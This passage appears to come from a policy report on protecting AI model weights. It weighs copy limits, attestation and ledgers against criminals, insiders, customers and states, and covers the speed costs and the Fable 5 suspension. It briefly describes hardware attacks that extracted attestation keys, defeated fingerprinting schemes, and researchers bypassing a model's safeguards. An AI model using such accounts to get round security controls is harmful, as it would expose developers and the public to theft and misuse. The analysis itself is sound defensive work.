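Endorsement would suit a developer that rents space from a few large data centres. It doesn't protect against insiders with access to an endorsed machine, as Sakurai acknowledges, or against hardware that someone tampered with before delivery. It also does little to reduce the risk in the hospital's case. The hospital could truthfully sign a certificate saying that it owns the server, but the developer worries about what the hospital might do with it. An independent guard would help, but would make the arrangement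 much more like a rented data centre.

### Repairing the hardware

Memory encryption that scrambled the same data differently each time would address the cause of the 2025 attacks, because an observer would no longer see repeated patterns. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot make this change by updating existing processors, so customers would need new ones. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such a fix, partly because Intel dropped its older, stronger design for reasons that included speed.

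The manufacturers have made smaller improvements. Newer AMD processors can hide even the encrypted contents of memory from the server's software, but Chuang and colleagues got around this by reading the physical connection to the memory. After BadRAM, an earlier attack by the KU Leuven team, AMD also added a firmware check for a form of memory tampering. The check runs when the server starts, and the attestation report includes its result. Battering RAM can avoid the check by starting its interference later.

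Intel describes a memory-encryption mode that stores a 29-bit check value with the data. Randomly altered data would have about a one in 537 million chance of matching that value. The check can expose some kinds of tampering, but it cannot reveal an attacker who only reads memory, as the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks did.

A tamper-responding enclosure, like the one proposed for the secure weight module, would erase the keys before an intruder could read them. Some programmable chips already have voltage and temperature sensors that can trigger erasure. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger it deliberately, which might disable a heart monitor or a satellite at a critical moment. Needless erasure would be less serious for a language model in a data centre, since the developer could inspect the server and send the key again.

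The Trustless TEE Initiative is a research project to build a signing chip that recreates its key from tiny variations in its silicon, so probing the chip tends to destroy the key. According to the forum post, this is a four-year programme, and a complete protected processor is further away.

Developers can act sooner by limiting what a successful attack would yield. They could approve individual processors instead of accepting every genuine one, and keep their most valuable models in data centres whose guards they have reason to trust. These steps would make a key stolen from an unrelated server much less useful, but they would not stop an approved customer from extracting the weights from its own machine.

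### Keys that an update cannot replace

Attackers might also find a weakness in the mathematics behind a signature or encryption method. AMD's processors sign their attestation reports with a method based on elliptic curves, according to Asad and colleagues. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one and forge those signatures. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but in August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published replacement methods designed to resist quantum computers.

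Still, cryptography sometimes needs replacing, and this is hard to do in hardware. Both companies plan to finish their own move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Much of that work is changing software, but a manufacturer cannot update a key it has fixed permanently in a chip. Making the key permanent prevents the chip's owner from tampering with it, but the owner may have to buy a new processor if the key is no longer safe.

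## Which attackers the controls could stop

The attacks researchers demonstrated on protected servers in 2025 used cheap equipment but required someone to open the machine. A hospital technician could do that easily, while a criminal gang on another continent usually could not, even if its members were better hackers. The effectiveness of copy limits, attestation and ledgers therefore depends on who wants the weights and what they can already access.

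### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND grades attacks by the people, time and money behind them. Each level includes everything that the levels below it can do.

| Level | Typical attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
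| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, in ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

Resources define each OC level, and the attackers listed for it are only examples. So a state that assigns ten people to an attack for a few months is running an OC3 operation.

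Each attacker level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A laboratory at SL3 should withstand attackers up to OC3, but it isn't expected to withstand a state agency's ordinary operations. To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each of its 38 methods of attack was for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence belongs at the lowest level where the method it counters scored above 1. For example, if a method scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 2 for OC3, the defence against it would start at SL3. Eight of the methods scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for states, so a company that is worried only about criminals can set aside those eight.

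These scores are expert judgements, not measured success rates. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, 6 government security specialists, 6 people from the security industry, 4 independent AI experts and 2 insider-threat specialists. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and each score is a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts largely agreed about attackers up to OC3 and the danger from insiders, but disagreed much more about states, physical break-ins, supply chains and the recruitment of staff. The lower security levels therefore have firmer support than SL4 and SL5.

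RAND suspects it has underestimated what states can do, because the public learns of only some of their operations. Its scores also assume an average technology company with common protections as the victim, so they do not show how much harder hardware binding would make theft.

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker levels and added five security levels for know-how, along with 44 methods of attack. A company might protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. The people the team consulted rated attacks through staff as highly feasible even for amateurs. At the two highest levels, a company might need isolated, shielded buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. It may be unable to arrange some of these without a government's help.

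### How well protected the laboratories are

In 2024, RAND thought companies would have to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more optimistic about the lower security levels. They say most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required for those levels, and that companies can probably start on level 3 now.

Neither study grades a named company, and a judgement worded with "might" is much weaker evidence than an audit. The companies' own statements are more specific. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls alongside Claude Opus 4, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments, which corresponds roughly to OC3. However, this is the company's description of its own defences, and it is now a year and a half old. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's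 levels to set security goals, but that does not show that the company has met them.

An assessment of a laboratory also leaves out the businesses that run models on its behalf, which may be less secure.

### Casual copiers and criminals

Casual copiers are people who download a leaked file or pass a licensed copy to a friend. Most people who obtained LLaMA after it leaked were in this group. A copy limit should work well against them, since an encrypted file is useless without its key and few of them would try to attack a chip. Nobody has yet distributed a frontier model with such a limit, so this is an inference, but the history of copy protection supports it. The protection lasts only until a more capable attacker publishes an unlocked copy.

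The breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 are a useful test of whether the controls could stop criminals. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), says the company stated in its first notice that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. In a statement of 9 November, quoted by Claims Journal, the company disclosed that the breach had reached some customers' "incomplete models".

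Chinese-language news reports describe these as model weights. "Incomplete" could mean that the attackers reached only part of a file, or that the customer had not finished training the model. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, uses a word that means "unfinished", which suggests the second. The difference matters because a model saved partway through training will usually run, perhaps badly, but a fragment of a file usually will not. The weights would also be worth less to a thief if the customer was fine-tuning an open-weight model, because the thief would gain only what that extra training had added.

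In the later breach, according to the company's account quoted by Greig, intruders came in through a cloud provider and ran an "unauthorized workload" on Fireworks' development machines on 24 October. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

The attackers probably wanted access to the models rather than the weights. Fireworks linked the breaches to LLMJacking, in which criminals take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators found that this could cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day. Stolen access is more convenient for criminals than stolen weights because the victim supplies and pays for the computers. A copy limit does not prevent this, because the unauthorized user runs the model on approved hardware.

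Attested key release might have limited the later breach. If the weights had been encrypted, the key server would not have released the key to the intruders' own software, because its hash would not have matched an approved one. But engineers constantly change the code on development machines, so someone would have had to approve each new version, and protected training is still unfinished. This part of the argument is inference, since no published account describes Fireworks using such a system.

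Stolen credentials are a problem for record-keeping too. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account, reports that an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had set up for Fireworks. Uber said that its alerts never fired. A ledger that recorded each use of a model would have a similar weakness, because an intruder's use would be recorded as permitted use by an authorised holder.

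### Insiders

In the best-documented insider case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding was also in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. The stolen pages covered Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a specialised network card. The department does not list model weights among the stolen material.

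A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand for now. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network.

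The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still lasted about 11 months, which supports the experts' worry that an insider does not need to be sophisticated.

The Ding case is weaker evidence that an insider could take weights. Even at a generous megabyte per page, the 2,000 pages he took come to 2 gigabytes, 1/500 the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A connection limited to 10 megabits a second would carry the pages in 27 minutes but would need more than nine days for the model. None of the three controls would have stopped Ding, because they protect weights and he took documents.

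Whether the controls could stop an insider who wants the weights depends on that person's job. Someone who uses the model only through an interface has no file to copy. An engineer who works with readable copies on the training systems can take one even if the finished model has a copy limit. The people who run the key server or decide which software to approve could authorise a machine of their own unless a colleague also had to agree. A ledger might help because employees may be more careful with a copy that carries their own mark, but no published study has measured this effect.

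### Customers and cloud operators

A customer who hosts the model has permission to hold the encrypted weights and unlimited time alone with the server. A copy limit would stop the customer's staff from simply copying a file, but the attacks on Intel and AMD servers suggest that copy limits and attestation would only delay a customer determined to extract the weights. A ledger could help the developer identify the customer if a copy became public, but not if the customer secretly ran extra copies in its own building.

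How well the controls work against a cloud operator depends on which of its employees is dishonest. The hardware should stop an administrator who has only software access from reading protected memory, although researchers bypassed this protection on one generation of AMD processors using only software. A technician in the building can do what a hosting customer can do, but with guards and cameras nearby.

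An outsider can also gain an operator's powers by breaking into its systems, which is roughly what happened in the second Fireworks breach. Cloud companies already sell protection against that kind of intruder. If Fireworks had kept its customers' weights inside protected hardware, an intruder who controlled its systems might still have been unable to read them. A ledger would add little, because the operator is not normally a registered holder of the weights.

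### States

States have the resources to keep trying. RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and repeated attempts against the same target raise the overall chance. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64 per cent.

Each attempt may also cost a state less than it seems to. In RAND's example, a browser flaw costs $500,000 to buy or discover, but a state that used it against 50 targets would spend only $10,000 per target. States also have plenty of staff. RAND cites a former FBI director's suggestion that China had more than 175,000 hackers. If so, a 1,000-person operation would occupy less than 0.6% of them.

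A state working remotely would probably target a weaker part of the copy limit than the encryption, such as the key server, the company that writes the approved software or the chip manufacturer. Encryption also removes one of the defender's advantages, because a terabyte of weights is slow to move and fairly easy to notice, whereas the key that unlocks it is only 32 bytes long. Hardware binding should still delay such a state, but any estimate of how long is a guess.

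Physical access makes the state's task much easier. University researchers took attestation keys from Intel servers, and a state can afford far better laboratories. It can also order a data centre on its own territory to cooperate. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services operate against companies at home, and the attacks it lists include armed break-ins and military takeover. The secure weight module might do better than current chips, but nobody has built one. Until someone does, the developer's main defence is choosing which countries to put the weights in.

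A ledger would have almost no effect on either kind of operation, since a state that steals a model for its own use has no reason to register the copy or publish it.

### Developers who choose to publish

The developer controls all three measures, so none of them can stop a developer from releasing its own weights. Signing is still useful because it lets people check that they have downloaded the genuine version. Anyone who thinks a model is too dangerous to publish has to rely on persuasion or law.

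### The actors and controls together

In the table, "evidence" means that a published test or incident bears directly on the judgement, and "inference" means that the judgement follows from the design or from similar cases. The entries for copy limits assume attested key release on hardware available in 2026.

| Actor | Copy limit | Attestation | Ledger with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual copiers (OC1) | Prevents use until someone unlocks a copy (inference) | Prevents key release to their machines (inference) | No effect (inference) |
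| Criminals (OC2 to OC3) | Prevents use of encrypted files, but not of stolen accounts (inference) | Prevents key release to unapproved software (inference) | Detects some copies that they sell or post (evidence) |
| Insiders (OC3) | Prevents copying by staff who have only an interface; no effect on training copies (inference) | Prevents key release to unapproved software, unless the insider approves it (inference) | May detect the source of a marked copy (inference) |
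| Customers who host the model | Delays (evidence) | Delays, because reports can be forged (evidence) | Detects some public leaks, but not private use (inference) |
| Cloud operators | Prevents most reading by administrators (inference); delays technicians (evidence) | Detects changed software if the chip is sound (inference) | No effect (inference) |
| States working remotely (OC4 to OC5) | Delays (inference) | Delays (inference) | No effect (inference) |
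| States with physical access (OC4 to OC5) | Delays, perhaps briefly (evidence) | Delays, perhaps briefly (evidence) | No effect (inference) |
| Developers who publish | No effect (evidence) | No effect (evidence) | Confirms that a copy is genuine, without limiting copies (evidence) |

Every table entry in which a control prevents something is an inference, while most of the evidence is about the controls' weaknesses. This is partly because researchers publish papers about the chips they break, but a thief who gives up on an encrypted file does not announce it, and the developer may never know. The table could therefore understate how well the controls stop criminals and casual copiers. It is less likely to understate how well they stop states, because states' successful attacks also tend to stay secret.

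### Whether AI-assisted hacking changes the ranking

RAND's experts judged what attackers could do in 2024. Since then, AI has taken over some of the skilled work that separated the attacker levels. An AI agent system carried out the entire July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The open model GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in Firefox releases into working attacks for about $1,000 per release, so an OC2 attacker with $10,000 could do this for about ten releases.

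This probably narrows the gap between criminals and states in ordinary hacking. If AI makes unreported flaws easy to find, criminals could get access to a large supply of them, which was one of the methods RAND's experts disagreed about most. The Firefox result does not show that AI can find such flaws, because the model worked from published fixes and its attacks would fail against anyone who had already updated.

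States keep their other advantages. AI does not give a criminal gang a recruit on the laboratory's staff, a technician who can open a server or the power to compel a data centre. The order of the attacker levels therefore stays the same, but a company that used to worry only about OC2 attackers may now need SL3 defences.

AI hacking tools make it more likely that an intruder will take control of a server's ordinary software. This strengthens the case for hardware binding, whose main purpose is to protect the weights even after that happens. But attackers can also use AI to search for flaws in the code of the key server and the approved software, which favours small, simple systems such as the proposed weight module.

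Defenders can use the same tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the attack, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company. In 2024 most of RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks aimed specifically at AI systems was very uncertain, and RAND called for more research. Repeating the exercise with current models would be more useful than adjusting the old scores.

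### Preventing a leak and containing one

Copy limits and attestation can protect a model only until a readable copy of its weights gets out. After that, they can protect only later models. A ledger is mostly useful after the leak, when the developer is trying to find the source.

If only the encrypted file has leaked, the weights still have some protection, but the developer cannot change the key on a stolen copy. An attacker can store the file and wait for a chance to steal the key. Separate keys for each customer would limit the damage.

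How far a readable copy spreads depends largely on who took it. Someone who posts the weights on a public site makes them available to anyone, but the developer finds out quickly and can warn others. A criminal who sells them privately reaches fewer people and has a reason to stop buyers from sharing them. A state that steals the weights may be the only new holder, and the developer may never learn of the theft.

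A copy stolen by a state could leak to the public years later, from a building the developer cannot protect. RAND includes several US intelligence agencies among the well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

According to 杨, Fireworks responded to the breach by replacing the affected credentials, isolating the compromised systems and temporarily stopping customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. It also moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. These measures make another theft harder, but they cannot recover any weights the attackers copied in October.

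## What the controls cost legitimate users

To improve security, Fireworks temporarily stopped customers, including those who had done nothing wrong, from uploading and downloading their own datasets. Copy limits, attestation and ledgers also inconvenience legitimate users. Engineers have measured how much protected chips slow models down, but not most of the other burdens on users.

### How much slower protected chips are

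The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown from Nvidia's confidential computing at under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. These figures match those in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which compared the same models running on an H100 chip with protection on and off.

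Zhu and colleagues measured speed by sending one request at a time. The smaller model produced 132 tokens a second without protection and 123 with it. The larger one showed no loss, but it produced only about 2.5 tokens a second either way, less than half the speed they consider necessary for comfortable reading. Protection added little delay partly because the model was already so slow, so the result is weak evidence about large models in commercial use. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also found modest losses of 4 to 8 per cent on the H100.

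A busier service lost more speed. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, sent a steady stream of requests to one H100 on Google's cloud. With the protection on, total output fell by 15 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights and 17 per cent for one with 30 billion, and the first token took 22 and 28 per cent longer to arrive. (The paper gives the losses in output as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the protected speed rather than the unprotected speed.) The larger model may have lost more because it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, which gives the chip less arithmetic to do and makes fixed delays a larger share of the total time.

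In tests on Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, those delays came from sending commands and data over an encrypted connection from the main processor. Arithmetic inside the chip ran at almost full speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a widely used program sent about 185 commands for each round of tokens, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. A server that handles more users in each round spreads the same delay over more work.

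The slowdown from protection depends heavily on software. With standard software, an 8-billion-weight model on a B200 chip produced 39 per cent less output, because protection stopped the chip from sending back one result while it calculated the next. With modified software, a 72-billion-weight model lost less than 1 per cent in most tests and 6.5 per cent in the worst. These tests used different models, but a separate measurement showed that the software change brought the time per token back to normal.

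*The Serialized Bridge* found losses of 1 to 28 per cent on the B300 chip, and changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss in one test. With the same model and software, the loss was about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell chip and 26 per cent on the B300. Faster arithmetic makes the fixed delays a larger share of the total time, so newer chips will not necessarily reduce the loss. Most of these B300 figures come from single runs.

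The table gives each loss as a share of normal output.

| Test | Chip | Model and workload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | 8 billion weights, one request at a time | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | 70 billion, compressed, one request at a time | About 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 7 billion, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 30 billion, 5 requests a second | 17% |
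| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | B200 | 8 billion, standard software, 64 requests at once | 39% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | Eight B200s | 229 billion, tuned software, long answers | About 3% |
| *The Serialized Bridge* | B300 | 120 billion, light load | 1% |
| *The Serialized Bridge* | B300 | 26 billion, heavy load | 28% |

Frontier models need several chips, which also have to encrypt the data they send each other. The 229-billion-weight model lost about 3 per cent when its answers were around 2,000 tokens long, but 14 per cent when they were 256 tokens long. Training on eight chips took 11 to 13 per cent longer, and 24 per cent longer in a lower-precision format. The largest model tested had 397 billion weights, so we can still only guess the loss for a trillion-weight model.

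A company that needs 1,000 chips without protection would need about 31 more at a 3 per cent loss and about 640 more at a 39 per cent loss. Both Blackwell papers come from companies that sell confidential computing, which have a commercial reason to show that low losses are possible. However, both papers also report the high losses that customers are likely to see with standard software.

### Faults, outages and offline machines

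Protected chips are harder to debug. Protected mode disables Nvidia's tools for tracing work inside the chip, because detailed records could leak secrets. One early B200 run suggested a 16 per cent performance loss because earlier programs had left the chip in a bad state, when the workload's real loss was 2 per cent. Protected mode also blocks direct transfers between a graphics chip and a network card, which makes it harder to split a model's work across several servers. The B200 tests did not measure this effect.

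Starting a model can also take longer. Loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b onto a protected B300 took 287 seconds with the default software, and a custom loader cut this to 8.4 seconds. The delay matters most when customers are waiting for a failed server to be replaced.

Attested key release adds another thing that can fail. If a key server is available 99.9 per cent of the time, no new machine can start the model for almost nine hours a year. A second key server would shorten these outages but also give attackers another target. If the developer loses the key, every encrypted copy becomes useless.

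Offline users must choose how long their licences should last. If a ship carries a protected model with a 30-day licence and spends six weeks at sea, the model stops working almost two weeks before the ship reaches port. A 90-day licence avoids this, but someone who steals the server could use the model for up to three months. Gomes accepts that offline licences give up some real-time control in exchange for flexibility. If an expired licence only slowed the chip, the model might still be usable for office work, but perhaps not for controlling machinery.

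### Research, dependence and private records

Some research requires the weights themselves. Scientists who study how a model reaches its answers have to read its internal calculations, which a text-only interface does not show. Nasery and colleagues also needed full access to the marked models to defeat eight of ten fingerprinting schemes. A strict copy limit could therefore prevent outsiders from discovering that a related control does not work.

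Other research does not require the weights file. For example, Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A developer could also let researchers run approved experiments inside protected hardware, but it would then decide whether to allow each experiment, including any likely to embarrass it.

Customers also become more dependent on the chip manufacturer. Allen and colleagues point out that buyers cannot rule out a secret arrangement between a manufacturer and a spy agency that could let a fake machine pass attestation. Even an honest manufacturer might stop supporting an old processor, and the customer would then have to replace a server that still works. Gomes notes that Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced AI chips and TSMC dominates their manufacture, so a dissatisfied customer has few alternatives.

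A public provenance ledger can reveal business secrets to competitors, such as which models a hospital has licensed and which new ones it has made from them. Thieves can use the same entries to find out who holds valuable weights. The operator could replace names with random codes that only auditors can match to organizations, but outsiders could then verify less for themselves. A log that can't be altered also conflicts with privacy laws that let people ask for their personal data to be erased, so personal data should be kept out of it.

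### Harm from earlier copy protection

In 2005 Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs that installed copy-protection software on customers' Windows computers. One version hid itself with techniques common in malware, and virus writers could use it to hide their own files. Sony BMG's first removal tool created another security hole. The company recalled the discs and settled several lawsuits.

A hospital that hosts a closed model would take a similar risk, because it would run software it may not be able to inspect on a server that handles patients' records. Attestation would show that the software is the approved version, but not that it is safe. Independent reviewers could check the code before the hospital installs it, and the hospital could keep the server away from its other systems.

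The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made the Sony BMG problem harder to expose. The Act generally forbids people to bypass a technical lock on a copyrighted work or to distribute tools for doing so. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, found security problems in the CD software but waited several weeks to publish while he consulted lawyers about the Act. In 2001 a music industry group had used the Act to threaten his supervisor, Edward Felten, over a paper on breaking music watermarks. Felten's team withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another that summer.

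An exemption now covers much good-faith security research, but officials reconsider it every three years. It is unclear whether the Act would protect model weights, because US copyright requires a human author and a training program produces the weights. The software around them is easier to copyright, so a researcher who broke a lock covering both could still face a claim. Legal risk does not stop all such work, since university teams attacked Intel and AMD chips in 2025 and published their results. It probably deters independent researchers more, because they have no university lawyers.

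Suppliers can also misuse a lock in a commercial dispute. In 1993 a British court convicted a software supplier under the Computer Misuse Act for using a time lock to disable a customer's program during a payment dispute. The offence was an unauthorised change to the customer's computer, so a clear warning in the contract might have made the lock lawful. An expiring licence for model weights would probably carry such a warning, but the customer would still be in a weak position in a billing dispute if the developer could refuse to renew. A contract could require several weeks' notice, or have an independent key holder keep the model running until a court decides.

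### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order can also end access to an AI model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access without a licence. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the department threatened criminal and civil penalties in its letter but did not explain there why the restrictions were necessary.

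The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including American customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

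Attestation would not have solved this problem, because it identifies a machine and its software but not the user's citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive for Americans but would require companies to collect more personal information from everyone.

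The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, so it argued that the researchers' finding did not justify a recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so others can check part of the claim.

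The process was fast and had few checks. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the department's export control bureau told Congress that no interagency review had taken place or was required. A Harvard Law Review blog essay questions whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as "releasing" its technology under the export rules, which have distinguished potential access to technology from its actual disclosure.

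On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Users still have harmless requests flagged more often during routine coding, because Anthropic added a filter to block the technique in Amazon's report. The filter stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

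The suspension began three days after launch, so most customers had not had time to become dependent on Fable 5. It lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's other models available. Users of Mythos 5 had fewer substitutes. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reported concern among European and Canadian leaders that US rules could cut off their projects.

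Anthropic could do this because customers used the models over the internet. Copy limits would give developers a similar power over weights on customers' own machines. A customer with a month-long offline licence could probably have used a protected copy of Fable 5 throughout the suspension, unless the law required the customer to stop. A customer whose machine needed a new key every day would have lost access within a day. Nobody can switch off an ordinary downloaded file this way, so a foreign hospital could keep using it, but a government would find it harder to stop misuse.

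### Countries with little computing power

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with graphics chips. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Many countries therefore choose between sending data abroad and running small open-weight models on ordinary servers.

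A rule that allowed models to run only on recent protected chips would remove the second option for many of them. Ordinary server processors with protection would partly replace those chips, since *Confidential LLM Inference* found that the protection reduced the processors' output by less than 10 per cent. But in one comparison Gomes cites, graphics chips ran models about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors, so countries that rely on ordinary processors would still run models much more slowly.

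The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold in under two years, according to an estimate Gomes quotes. Lower costs make foreign services more affordable, but a country that relies on them can still lose access, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Gomes suggests that development banks could pay for the first protected chips in public services, and that regional bodies such as the African Union could run the attestation checks. Regional control would reduce dependence on foreign inspectors, but not on foreign chipmakers.

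### What users gain

Protected hardware also benefits the people who have to pay for it, because it lets them run closed models on their own premises and keeps their questions private on other people's servers. Allen and colleagues list several companies that already sell this kind of private access. They also describe an alternative that relies on cryptography alone, in which several parties compute together without showing one another their data. One leading system of this kind needed about five minutes to produce a single token from a 7-billion-weight model, a delay that makes even a 39 per cent slowdown small by comparison.

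For a customer who would have bought confidential computing for privacy anyway, a copy limit that uses the same hardware causes little further slowdown. The main additional burdens are the licence, the key server and the risk of losing access.

Privacy can conflict with other safeguards. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's restrictions, and says this has imposed real costs with customers. If Fable 5 ran on a hospital's own server and sent nothing back, the hospital would have more privacy, but Anthropic could not monitor misuse in the same way. A copy limit would control where the model runs, but it would not let the developer see how people use it.

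### Who pays under a narrow or a general rule

How these burdens fall on legitimate users depends mostly on how many models a rule covers. The table compares a rule that covers a few closed frontier models with one that covers every capable model, including open-weight ones.

| Cost | Narrow rule | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slower models and extra chips | Frontier developers and cloud companies, which may raise prices | Anyone who runs a model, including small firms and universities |
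| Engineering and key management | Developers with security teams | Many publishers and hosts with no security staff |
| Offline licences | A few customers that host closed models | Clinics, factories and ships that now run models freely |
| Lost access for research | A few outside researchers, since most never had these weights | Most researchers who study open-weight models |
| Dependence on chip manufacturers and key holders | Customers who can often switch to another model | Whole countries, with few models left to switch to |
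| Loss of privacy in ledgers | A small number of licensed companies | Potentially millions of ordinary users |

Under a narrow rule, most of the direct costs fall on companies that can afford them and that benefit from keeping their weights secret, though customers who depend on a frontier model would still risk losing it. Many of the people who had to comply with a general rule would have no secret to protect. At an hour each, registering the more than two million public models on Hugging Face would take more than 1,000 people a full year.

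Gomes's copy limit is narrow, but the same proposal would also require signed records of training runs well below the frontier. These records would be cheaper than a copy limit but would affect many more developers.

A narrow rule can also become broad if nobody updates it. If a rule covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, then as chips become cheaper, universities and small companies will train models above that threshold that are no longer close to the frontier. Regulators could avoid this by raising the threshold regularly and exempting each model once open-weight models can do the same things.
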